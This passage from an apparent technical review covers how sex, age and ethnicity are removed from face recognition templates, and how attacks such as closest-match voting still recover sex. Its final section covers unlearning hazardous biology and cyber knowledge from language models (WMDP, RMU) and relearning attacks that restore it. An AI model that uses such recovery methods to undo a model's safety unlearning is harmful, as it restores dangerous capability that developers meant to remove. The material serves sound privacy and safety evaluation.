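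*Multi-IVE*, by Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, extends IVE to sex, age and ethnicity together. It compares deleting numbers in the order ranked by decision trees with a label-free control that deletes them in random order. On ArcFace embeddings, the ranking was no better than the random order. After about 400 of the 512 numbers were deleted, a newly trained neural network still predicted sex with about 85% accuracy and age with about 60%. On embeddings from another network, MagFace, the attributes were easier to predict after ranked deletion than after random deletion.

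A likely reason is that the attribute is spread across many numbers. Rotating all embeddings together changes every number but no cosine similarity, so training does little to concentrate sex in a few fixed places. Suppose that sex shifts each of 512 independent numbers by the same small amount, and that a probe using all of them is right 98% of the time. The strength of the combined signal grows with the square root of how many numbers the probe uses, so with any 112 of them it would still be right about 83% of the time. Ranking the numbers could not help, because all of them are equally informative.

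Multi-IVE therefore converts the embeddings into principal components, deletes some, and converts the result back into 512 numbers. Here, deleting by rank lowered the attackers' accuracy more than deleting at random, but it also damaged recognition more. With 300 components deleted, the attackers' accuracy was 82% for sex, 61% for age and 72% for ethnicity. By the end of the procedure, their average accuracy over the three attributes was 42.8%, close to the 39% expected from guessing, but the equal error rate for recognition had reached 34.5%. Always keeping the first five components reduced the error rate to 13.6% but raised the attackers' average accuracy to 48.7%.

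Such controls are rare. When Öztürk and colleagues compared removal methods for face templates under a common protocol, Multi-IVE was the only earlier method whose developers had included one.

### Splitting identity from the attribute

In *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues proposed PFRNet, which splits the template instead of trimming it. An encoder turns a 512-number template into an identity code of 496 numbers and a sex code of 16 numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the template from both codes. Training also pushes the sex codes of women and men apart and makes their identity codes more alike. The system then stores only the identity code.

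To make the identity codes alike, PFRNet minimises

$$L_\alpha=\bigl\|\langle z^{\alpha}\rangle_{\text{women}}-\langle z^{\alpha}\rangle_{\text{men}}\bigr\|,\qquad \alpha=1,2 .$$

Here $z^{\alpha}$ is the identity code with each number raised to the power $\alpha$, and the angle brackets denote the average over a group. When both terms are zero, each number has the same average and spread among women as among men.

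This condition does not constrain how the numbers vary together. Suppose a code has two numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. Half the women have (1, 1) and the other half have (−1, −1). Half the men have (1, −1) and the other half have (−1, 1). Each number averages 0 in both groups, and its square is always 1, so the loss is zero. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

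Bortolato and colleagues trained PFRNet on CelebA and measured what remained with logistic regression:

| Collection | Sex accuracy: before | After | Equal error rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 98.2% | 56.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| LFW | 95.1% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Adience | 85.5% | 49.8% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

These results look much better than those for IVE, which left accuracies of 78% to 87% in the same tests. But logistic regression is a linear probe, and the theorem behind LEACE shows that equal averages are enough to make such probes fail. The loss with $\alpha=1$ trains PFRNet to equalize the averages, so the test could not show whether nonlinear information remained.

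*ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues) extends the approach to attributes with more than two groups. It also splits the template, but then replaces each person's attribute code with the average from the training data and decodes the result into an ordinary template. Protected templates can therefore still be compared with unprotected ones. Each attribute has its own module, so users could choose which attributes to hide.

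The team tested ASPECD on five face recognition networks with three kinds of attacker, including a neural network, and reported the best attacker's result. The table shows the AUROC after removing first ethnicity and then sex, along with the false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1%:

| Network | Sex: before | After | Ethnicity: before | After | False non-matches: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
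| CosFace | 0.991 | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.746 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.798 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| ArcFace | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.743 | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| AdaFace | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.568 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| MagFace | 0.912 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.634 | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Sex remained easy to read on the three networks where it was initially easiest to read. Removing sex before ethnicity hid it better, with an AUROC of about 0.82 on ArcFace, but false non-matches on that network rose to about 50%. PFRNet did no better than ASPECD in these stricter tests. Its ArcFace result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92 for sex, whereas the original evaluation reported near-chance figures.

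### Storing what a face is not

Negative face recognition hides attributes by storing deliberately wrong values. In *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) first expand a FaceNet embedding from 128 numbers to 4,096. They then replace each number with a label for its range, such as low, medium or high, and swap each label for a different one chosen at random, so a true "medium" is stored as "low" or "high".

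When the person returns, the system computes the true labels from the new photograph and counts how many agree with the stored ones. Unusually, a low count means a match. If two people's true templates have different labels in $D$ places, and there are $k$ possible labels, the expected number of agreements is

$$\frac{D}{k-1} .$$

Suppose there are three labels and a new photograph of the same person differs from the original in 20% of places. About 10% of its labels will then agree with the stored template, compared with about 30% for a stranger whose photograph differs in 60% of places. The method needs a template as long as 4,096 places so that the random choices typically move these shares by less than one percentage point.

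The wrong labels still carry information, because knowing that a value is not "low" makes "medium" and "high" more likely. If all three labels are equally common, each true label carries 1.58 bits, and its replacement reveals 0.58 bits. A classifier can combine thousands of these weak clues.

How much the method seems to hide depends heavily on the classifier. Terhörst and colleagues' reported reductions imply the following accuracies on ColorFeret with three labels:

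| Attribute | Random forest: before | After | SVM: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 93.4% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| Age | 49.2% | 34.3% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| Race | 82.2% | 70.2% | 88.7% | 85.1% |

The equal error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.2%. The overview by Osorio-Roig and colleagues lists the reductions for the random forest next to the starting accuracies of stronger classifiers, which makes the protection look better than it was. An attacker who chose the SVM could have predicted sex or race almost as accurately as without the protection.

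Terhörst and colleagues also warn that an attacker might reconstruct the original labels from several negative templates made from the same true template. If there are three possible labels and both wrong ones have appeared at a given position, the third must be the original. Five such templates would reveal about 94% of the original labels. They therefore recommend training the expansion network differently for each database.

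### Shuffling the blocks

*PE-MIU* (Terhörst, Riehl and colleagues, 2020) cuts the template into small blocks and stores them in random order. A template with blocks A, B and C might be stored as C, A, B for one person and B, A, C for another. An ordinary classifier relies on each number having the same meaning in every template, so it works poorly on shuffled ones. To compare two templates, the system pairs up their blocks to get the best overall match. The method needs no training and no attribute labels.

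On LFW, the accuracy of predicting sex fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, while the equal error rate rose only from 0.49% to 0.56%. Results were similar on Adience and ColorFeret, where sex was predicted with 44.7% and 51.9% accuracy. On their own, these figures suggest that the method hid sex completely and barely affected recognition.

### Reading sex from the closest matches

Osorio-Roig and colleagues doubted that a template could keep nearly all its power to identify a person yet reveal nothing about sex. Their test uses the recognition system's own similarity scores. To recognise someone despite changes in pose and lighting, the system must give high scores to similar faces, including those of some strangers. Howard and colleagues had found that strangers with high similarity scores tend to share a sex. If protection preserves these scores well enough for recognition, it also preserves this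 tendency.

The attack works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of people whose sex is known, one per person, with about as many women as men. Run them through the protection method.
2. Compare the stolen template with each of these protected templates.
3. Predict the sex from the closest matches.

The attacker needs to be able to run the protection method but does not need to know how it works. The labelled people do not need to include the owner of the stolen template.

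Suppose the five closest matches to a stolen template are these invented people:

| Person | Similarity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.46 | Woman |
| Beth | 0.43 | Woman |
| Carl | 0.41 | Man |
| Dina | 0.40 | Woman |
| Emil | 0.38 | Man |

If the system requires a similarity of 0.60, none of these people counts as a match, and the owner remains unidentified. But three of them are women and two are men, so a majority vote still labels the owner a woman. The attacker can also compare the average similarity for equal numbers of women and men. The two closest women average 0.445 and the two closest men 0.395, which again suggests that the owner is a woman.

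Voting helps because one misleading neighbour no longer decides the result. With PFRNet, the closest match had the right sex 75% of the time on average. If neighbours' errors were independent, a vote among five would be right about 90% of the time. It was right only 78% of the time, probably because a face that resembles one person of the opposite sex tends to resemble others too. With 201 neighbours, the average fell to 71%, since distant neighbours are less informative.

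The researchers always took the labelled photographs from a different collection than the stolen templates. They also trained four ordinary classifiers on the protected templates: one that looks up the nearest examples, and SVMs with three different kernels. The table gives the accuracy for sex of the best of these classifiers in each setting, and of averaging over the ten closest women and the ten closest men:

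| Method | Labelled photographs | Stolen templates | Best classifier | Closest matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 81.4% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
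| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 62.1% | 83.1% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 93.9% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Choosing the best way to combine the matches gave averages of about 89% for PE-MIU and 80% for PFRNet. Osorio-Roig and colleagues contrast these with classifier averages of about 52% and 65% for attacks between LFW and Adience, but those come from the SVM with a sigmoid kernel, the weakest of the four classifiers in these settings. The best classifiers averaged about 63% for PE-MIU and 76% for PFRNet over all the settings in the table.

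The closest-match attack therefore revealed more about PE-MIU than about PFRNet. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel had already predicted sex from PFRNet's codes with 75% to 86% accuracy in three of the four settings, and it was more accurate than the closest-match attack when the labelled photographs came from CelebA. Replacing logistic regression with a nonlinear probe would have exposed most of the leak. Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest that CelebA was a poor choice for the closest-match attack because PFRNet had been trained on it and probably suppressed sex better in those faces.

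### Removing information and disguising it

Information has been removed from a template if no later calculation can recover it, and otherwise has only been disguised. PE-MIU illustrates the difference because it keeps all of the template's numbers and loses only their order. The system can largely undo the shuffling when it compares two templates, so an attacker who has the system can do the same.

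The nearest-example classifier's results support this reading. It uses almost the same idea as the closest-match attack, but on PE-MIU it reached only 58% to 62%, while the attack reached 83% to 94%. This is most likely because the classifier compared the numbers in their stored order, while the attack realigned the blocks first. An attacker could probably do better by aligning every template with one reference face and training an ordinary classifier on the result.

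PFRNet is a mixture of the two. It discards the sex code, which changes the template irreversibly, and none of the attacks on it did as well as the best classifiers on the original templates, which reached 91% to 97%. PFRNet may therefore have removed some information about sex, although a stronger attacker might still find it. What remained was in a form that a linear probe could not use.

Disguising templates still gives some protection against a thief who has them but cannot run the protection method or its comparison step, though it gives little against anyone with access to the software. The attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues also needs similarity scores, which encryption can hide as long as the key stays secret.

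Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested only two methods because others had been superseded or their developers could not supply the templates or code. They tried to infer only sex, as hardly any available software protected other attributes. Their classifiers used basic settings without tuning, so a better-trained neural network might narrow the gap between classifiers and closest matches. That would make the protection look worse, since leakage depends on the best attacker.

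A later evaluation covers more attributes. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) applied negative face recognition and PE-MIU's shuffling to face embeddings and found that the embeddings still leaked sex, ethnicity and age under either method.

### How little is known about age

Most tests of these methods cover sex, and fewer cover ethnicity. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, complained that researchers had not investigated race and age well. Research on age has improved little since. Rot and colleagues tested ASPECD only on sex and ethnicity, and Öztürk and colleagues used the same two attributes in their comparison.

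The main evidence on age comes from IVE, Multi-IVE and negative face recognition, none of which convincingly removed age information while keeping recognition intact. Melzi and colleagues' test is the easiest to interpret because it used equal numbers of people aged under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy was still 60% after 400 numbers were deleted. Negative face recognition reduced the SVM's accuracy for age on Adience from 60.4% to about 54%, a similar drop to the one on ColorFeret.

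Kaushik and colleagues' data add only limited support. One of their two datasets has pictures of 80 people, and about 60% of the pictures belong to the group aged 23 to 40, so always guessing that group would be correct about 60% of the time. The other dataset has 597 people, but their ages are other people's estimates.

Results for sex are an unreliable guide to age. A person's photographs may span many years, so a network that learns to match them may learn to ignore age. That may be why age was harder to predict than sex even from untreated templates, and it could make age easier to remove without harming recognition. These studies do not settle how well age can be removed. They sorted people into broad age groups, so they do not show how closely an attacker could estimate someone's age in years. Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggested trying the closest-match attack on age but did not do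 so.

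## What perfect removal must cost

A template that identifies its owner also determines every fixed fact about that person, including sex and ethnicity. No removal method can avoid the limit this sets, however well it handles nonlinear patterns. Öztürk and colleagues express the argument in terms of uncertainty. Write $Y$ for a person's identity, $C$ for the attribute and $R$ for the stored template. Each person has one label for sex, so anyone who knows $Y$ knows $C$. If $R$ determines $Y$, then $R$ also determines $C$, and

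$$H(C\mid R)=0 .$$

Independence would require $H(C\mid R)=H(C)$, which is one bit when women and men are equally common. The two equations cannot both hold, so a template that is independent of sex must leave some doubt about whose it is.

### Looking up the owner

The same argument also implies an attack that needs no trained probe. Suppose an attacker steals a template and has a labelled photograph of its owner, perhaps from a staff web page. The attacker runs the photograph through the removal method, matches the result to the stolen template and reads the sex from the label. Unlike the closest-match attack on PFRNet and PE-MIU, which relied on strangers who look alike, this attack relies on recognition, so it works more reliably when the removal method preserves recognition better.

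Here the attacker already knew the owner's sex and learns only that the template belongs to that person, which recognition templates are designed to reveal. Removal can protect only people whose sex the attacker does not already know. Öztürk and colleagues therefore excluded 4 people in one test collection and 552 in another from their leakage tests, because these people shared a name with someone in the training data.

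Despite this limit, an attacker may be unable to predict the attribute of new people. Suppose a system gave everyone a random serial number as a template. Anyone with the full register could look up the sex behind each number, but an attacker with an incomplete copy would learn nothing from the numbers missing from it. Mutual information over a whole population measures what an attacker with the full register could learn. Face recognition cannot use random serial numbers, however, because it has to compute a matching template from each new photograph.

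### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information erasure must lose. Let $X$ be the original embedding and $Z$ the erased version. There are two ways to count what $Z$ reveals about the embedding and the attribute together, depending on which comes first:

$$I(Z;X)+I(Z;C\mid X)=I(Z;C)+I(Z;X\mid C).$$

The method computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, so $Z$ tells someone who already has $X$ nothing more about the attribute, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot exceed $H(X\mid C)$, the uncertainty about the embedding when the attribute is known. It follows that

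$$I(Z;X)\le I(Z;C)+H(X\mid C).$$

With perfect erasure, $I(Z;C)$ is zero, and at most $H(X\mid C)$ bits of information about the embedding remain. The paper writes this bound as $H(X\mid A)$, using $A$ for the attribute.

Consider eight equally likely people: Alice, Bea, Clara, Dora, Adam, Bob, Colin and David. Suppose that each person always produces the same embedding. Identity is then worth 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions can single out one person in eight. Sex is worth 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits that a perfectly erased code can keep. The table compares four ways of assigning codes:

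| Who shares a code | Information kept | Information about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Alice and Adam, Bea and Bob, Clara and Colin, Dora and David | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Alice and Adam, Bea and Bob; the others have their own codes | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Alice and Bea, Clara and Dora, Adam and Bob, Colin and David | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Pairing every woman with a man reaches the limit. The code narrows eight people down to one woman and one man, so the system can no longer distinguish Alice from Adam.

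A code that keeps 2.5 bits of identity information must leak at least 0.5 bits about sex, because at most 2 bits can be independent of sex. The code in the third row leaks exactly 0.5 bits. It reveals the sex of four people with certainty and gives no information about the sex of the other four, so an attacker would be right 75% of the time. The leak depends on which people a code confuses, as well as how many. Pairing women with women and men with men loses as much identity information as the perfect code but hides nobody's sex.

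The erasure funnel describes the whole trade-off. It is the smallest possible leakage $\epsilon(u)$ for a method that keeps at least $u$ bits of information about the embedding, and it lies between two bounds:

$$\max\{0,\;u-H(X\mid C)\}\;\le\;\epsilon(u)\;\le\;\frac{u\,I(C;X)}{H(X)} .$$

The lower bound on leakage stays at zero until $u$ reaches $H(X\mid C)$, then rises by one bit for each extra bit kept. The upper bound is the leakage from a crude method that releases the whole embedding with a certain probability and a blank otherwise. In the example with eight people, keeping 2.5 bits gives bounds of 0.5 and 0.83 bits. *Fundamental Limits* takes both bounds from 2017 work by Calmon and colleagues on a more general privacy problem.

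### Codes that reach the limit

The paper uses the term "perfect erasure function" for a transform that reaches the limit. For each group, the function maps embeddings one-to-one onto the same set of codes, so that each code is equally common in every group. Someone who has both the code and the attribute can recover the original embedding, but the code alone does not reveal the attribute. This works when the groups have the same number of possible embeddings and the same list of probabilities, regardless of which embedding has which probability.

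For groups that differ, the paper's method chooses a common distribution of codes, then assigns them partly at random, with as little randomness as it can find. According to the paper, such groups cannot reach the limit, but its proof considers only maps that always give an embedding the same code. Zamani and Skoglund (2024), in *Extended Functional Representation Lemma*, review results showing that randomised codes exactly reach $H(X\mid C)$ plus the permitted leakage whenever the embedding determines the attribute.

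An example with five women and three men shows how. The women divide the line from 0 to 1 into five equal stretches, one each, and the men divide the same line into three. Together, the ends of these stretches cut the line into seven segments. To encode a person, we pick a random point in that person's stretch and store the number of the segment it falls in. Women and men are both spread evenly over the whole line, so the segment number gives no information about sex, but combined with sex it identifies the person. This code keeps 2.05 bits about identity, the maximum for these eight people once sex is removed. It would be awkward for recognition, though, because the same person can get different codes on different days.

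The theory also assumes finite support, meaning that the list of possible embeddings is finite. The paper defends this with word embeddings, since English has a finite number of words and each has one fixed embedding. Face embeddings fit the assumption less well. Two photographs of one person almost never give identical embeddings, so nobody can list the possible embeddings and count how often each occurs. The embedding also varies with pose and lighting, and a code could keep many bits about those while losing the person's identity. The eight-person example avoids this problem by giving each person one embedding.

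Another assumption is that no embedding can belong to both groups. This is necessary because a perfect erasure function applies one map to women's embeddings and another to men's.

### Why real methods lose more

In a large population, perfect removal seems to leave most identity information intact. Identifying one of a million equally likely people takes about 20 bits, and if half are women, perfectly erasing sex removes one of those bits. The ideal code gives each woman the same code as one man, so everyone falsely matches one of the other 999,999 people, a false match rate of about one in a million. Erasing an attribute with four equal groups would remove 2 bits, and everyone would falsely match three people. A false match rate of $10^{-3}$ needs only about 1,000 equally common codes, or 10 bits.

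Yet real methods lose far more. In Öztürk and colleagues' comparison of removal methods for face templates, the best one brought sex prediction close to chance, but the true match rate at $10^{-3}$ fell from 97.6% to 82.4%. The information limit cannot explain a loss this large. The explanations that follow are conjectures, but each has some supporting evidence.

One possibility is that identity and sex share features. The ideal code pairs people from a fixed list, but a real transform must handle people it has never seen, using only their features. If most features that distinguish individuals also differ on average between women and men, removing that difference will also remove some information about identity. The conditional autoencoder's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the remaining content is independent of the attribute.

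Osorio-Roig and colleagues argue that some overlap between identity and sex information is nearly inevitable, though they acknowledge that nobody had proved or rigorously tested whether the two can be separated. Their closest-match attack assumes that preserving recognition also preserves which strangers look alike. But a method could keep the same error rates while producing different false matches. The ideal code does this by replacing false matches within each sex with false matches between the sexes. Their argument therefore applies only to methods that roughly preserve the original similarities, as most do.

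Results from Howard and colleagues suggest that the overlap is limited. In the five commercial face algorithms they tested, an average of only 14 of 333 components of the similarity scores grouped people significantly by sex and race. Components without significant grouping accounted for 62% of the variation. However, a test on 333 people could easily miss faint traces of sex and race, and a probe can combine many of them. Removing the last of those traces may cause the greatest loss of useful information.

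Iris recognition shows that identifying features need not be tied to demographics. Researchers think iris texture forms largely at random during development, and it differs even between a person's two eyes. Faces have fewer identifying features that form this way.

Limited data may also contribute to the loss. *Fundamental Limits* tested its functions on artificial embeddings drawn from a finite list, and the functions reached the limit when the groups had equal distributions. The paper then used them to erase gender from real embeddings of words and religion from those of online comments. The comments' embeddings had 3,072 numbers each, and the distributions had to be estimated from samples. The functions leaked less than earlier methods, but the original embeddings were about as hard to reconstruct as after FaRM or KRaM. The researchers suspect that imperfect estimates caused some of this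 loss, but the artificial and real tests used different measures of what survived, so we can't tell how much from comparing them.

For faces, choosing the wrong map could cause further errors. If a perfect erasure function misclassified sex in a random 4% of photographs, it would apply different maps to the two photographs in about 8% of same-person pairs, and those pairs would probably fail to match.

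The strict error rates of verification make any such damage more visible. Suppose that similarity scores for strangers and for the same person follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that removal reduces the distance between their averages from 5 to 4:

| Measure | Distance 5 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| True match rate at a false match rate of $10^{-3}$ | 97.2% | 81.9% |
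| True match rate at a false match rate of $10^{-4}$ | 90.0% | 61.1% |

The equal error rate still looks acceptable, but the true match rates fall sharply because a strict threshold is high enough to reject all but the most similar pairs of strangers. The best method in Öztürk and colleagues' comparison shows the same contrast, with accuracy on LFW pairs falling only from 99.8% to 97.2%. This explains why a modest loss of separation looks so large at strict thresholds, but not why removal reduces the separation.

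### Adding noise

A system can add random noise to the entire template instead of looking for the attribute. Kaushik and colleagues did this with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much an output can reveal. Here, the probabilities that any two embeddings produce a given noisy template may differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget. With a budget of 0.1, the factor is at most about 1.1, so the probabilities are nearly the same.

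The definition covers every difference between two embeddings, including those that distinguish people, so a small budget necessarily hides identity along with sex.

The team drew the noise for each number from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/\varepsilon$, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. They found the strongest protection at budgets $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the noise has an average size of 20. A typical number in an embedding of length 1 with 512 entries is about 0.04, so the noise is several hundred times larger than the signal.

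The formal guarantee is still weaker than the stated budget implies. The team scaled the noise to a distance of 2, the maximum ordinary distance between two embeddings of length 1. But Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute differences, which can reach about 45 for embeddings with 512 numbers. The real budget is therefore about 2.3, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 10.

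In practice the noise destroyed everything. The table gives results for ArcFace embeddings of the two photograph collections, with 80 and 597 people. Identification means naming the person in a picture:

| Treatment | Identification, 80 people | Sex, 80 people | Identification, 597 people | Sex, 597 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| Noise | 1.3% | 49.5% | 0.2% | 51.2% |
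| Compression and encryption | 97.8% | 52.2% | 84.4% | 50.0% |
| Compression and PolyProtect, no encryption | 97.0% | 96.3% | 84.3% | 90.0% |

Guessing would correctly identify 1.25% of pictures among 80 people and 0.17% among 597, so the noisy templates had collapsed and were useless for recognition. The results for other attributes are harder to interpret. After adding noise, Kaushik and colleagues report 77.8% accuracy for ethnicity among the 597 people, although the largest group makes up only 33% of them. Yet they also report an AUROC of 0.51 for ethnicity, which is about chance.

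Less noise would damage recognition less, but would probably harm identification before hiding a person's sex, since telling two groups apart takes much less information than telling hundreds of people apart. Noise has the advantage of being irreversible. If the system discards the original template, there is no key or hidden arrangement that an attacker could use to restore it.

### Comparing encrypted templates

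Encryption keeps the information but makes it unreadable without a key. With ordinary encryption, the system would have to decrypt templates before comparing them, but fully homomorphic encryption allows calculations on the encrypted numbers themselves. For example, a server without the private key can add two encrypted numbers and obtain their encrypted sum, but it can't read any of the three.

Kaushik and colleagues used a scheme that supports addition and multiplication, but cosine similarity also requires dividing by the lengths of the embeddings. They replaced the division with a polynomial approximation. To save time, they first trained a network to compress each embedding to 64 numbers. Their full system also applied PolyProtect, which combines the numbers in a template using polynomials with different settings for each person.

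As the table shows, compression and encryption together reduced identification accuracy by less than two percentage points. The effect on speed was much larger. Computing the encrypted similarity took 9.5 seconds for embeddings of 512 numbers and 1.1 seconds for embeddings of 64. At 1.1 seconds per comparison, searching a list of 10,000 people one at a time would take about three hours.

The team tested for leakage by training SVMs on the characters of the encrypted text. Any sound encryption scheme should produce chance results, so this test adds little to the mathematical case for the scheme's security. Some scores were far below chance. On the collection with 80 people, the SVM identified ethnicity correctly only 8% of the time, while always answering "white" would have been right 80% of the time. Such a low score reflects a poor classifier and unequal groups rather than extra protection.

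The limit on erasure still holds because encryption does not remove information. An encrypted template and the public key together determine the template's contents, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could recover them. Encryption relies on that calculation taking too long to carry out.

The protection therefore depends on the private key. Kaushik and colleagues present PolyProtect as a second layer of security in case the key leaks. It may make the original embedding harder to reconstruct, but it does little to hide attributes. Without encryption, a classifier still predicted sex from compressed and PolyProtect-transformed templates with 96.3% and 90.0% accuracy. Encryption can protect people from a thief, or from a rented server that compares their templates, as long as neither has the key, but an operator who holds the key can still decrypt the templates and infer their owners'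 sex or ethnicity.

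## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained language model

A face recognition system can hide a person's sex by changing the template its network produces. A language model has no single place to make such a change. Its knowledge of viruses or computer attacks is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it also uses many of the same weights for harmless biology and programming. Unlearning means changing these weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Developers could instead train a new model without the unwanted material, but this usually costs too much, so unlearning methods give a finished model a comparatively short round of extra training.

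Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. If a short round of training brings the answers back, unlearning does little to protect a published model.

### Training a probe and training the model

Training a probe to predict sex from templates doesn't change the templates, so if the probe works on new people, the templates must have contained information about sex.

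A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. A correct answer afterwards does not prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because further training changes the weights and the training text may itself contain the missing facts. The model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it again from the text. How to interpret the result therefore depends heavily on the text used.

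The ideal is the same as for templates. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a state in which the mutual information between the weights and the removed material approaches zero. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights. As with probes, recovering the knowledge can show that it remained, but failing to recover it can't show that it is gone.

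### The benchmark and the method of 2024

Most tests of this kind use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used its 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 computer security questions. WMDP also supplies text for unlearning. In biology, the forget set contains the scientific papers used to write the questions, and the retain set contains other biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude the questions' topics.

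The questions are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model might answer them well without being able to help anyone do harm, or answer them badly because it can no longer handle multiple-choice questions. To check for general damage, researchers also use MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

The same 2024 work introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called a representation. RMU trains the model to produce useless representations at one chosen layer when the text is hazardous. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as

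$$L=L_F+\alpha L_R,$$

$$L_F=E_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-c\,u\|^2,\qquad L_R=E_{x\sim D_R}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-M_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2 .$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is its representation in a frozen copy of the original.
- $L_F$ covers text from the forget set $D_F$. It pulls every token towards the same point, $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $c$ sets the distance.
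- $L_R$ covers text from the retain set $D_R$ and penalises any departure from the original representations.
- $\alpha$ sets the weight of keeping harmless knowledge relative to forgetting.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, two tokens have the representations (1, 2) and (2, −1), and $c\,u$ is (6, 0). After perfect training, both tokens would become (6, 0) in hazardous text, so later layers could not distinguish them. In harmless text they would keep their old values. The random direction must stay the same throughout training, because pulls towards many different directions would largely cancel out.

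This procedure gives little reason to expect the knowledge to disappear. Dang and colleagues follow the 2024 work in updating weights in only three early layers, so the weights in later layers don't change. Any hazardous knowledge in those later layers survives, and the model only loses its usual way of reaching it. Dang and colleagues describe the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge.

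### Where methods stood in 2026

RMU was still a standard baseline in 2026. Adaptive RMU, a later version, sets $c$ according to the size of the original representations. Other methods work on the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the hazardous text less probable. Its loss has no lower limit, so it can continue until the model breaks. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and its simpler variant SimNPO make smaller updates as the text becomes less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

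Atil and colleagues replaced RMU's squared distances with cosine similarity, so that only the direction of a representation matters. Their method also adjusts $\alpha$ during training. They scored each treated model by multiplying a measure of how close its WMDP accuracy was to chance by a measure of how far its MMLU accuracy was above chance, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Untreated | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine method |
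|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The two scores of zero almost certainly come from collapsed models, since the score is zero whenever MMLU accuracy is no better than guessing. The cosine method did best on three models but destroyed the fourth. RMU made almost no difference on three of the four.

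Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, also found that results depended on the model when they applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3 32B, biology accuracy was about 83% after ten of the methods, slightly above the original 81.5%. Adaptive RMU lowered it to 74.5%, and the remaining method reduced the model's overall accuracy to chance. Developers evidently have to tune an unlearning method for each model.

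### Bringing the knowledge back

Even where a method works, a low score may hold only for questions asked in one way. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to unlearn facts using English text. It passed the test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. When the unlearning text was in Hindi, forgetting carried over to the other languages even less reliably.

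Dang and colleagues examined a close relative of RMU. It adds a fixed vector to the original representation of hazardous text, where RMU replaces the representation with a fixed point. With a random vector, biology accuracy on the model Zephyr 7B fell from 63.9% to 26.8%. Guessing on 1,273 questions typically varies by about 1.2 points, so this result is compatible with guessing. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge in several ways, assuming an attacker who has the weights of both the original and the unlearned model and some of the unlearning text:

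| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% | 58.4% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% | 55.9% |
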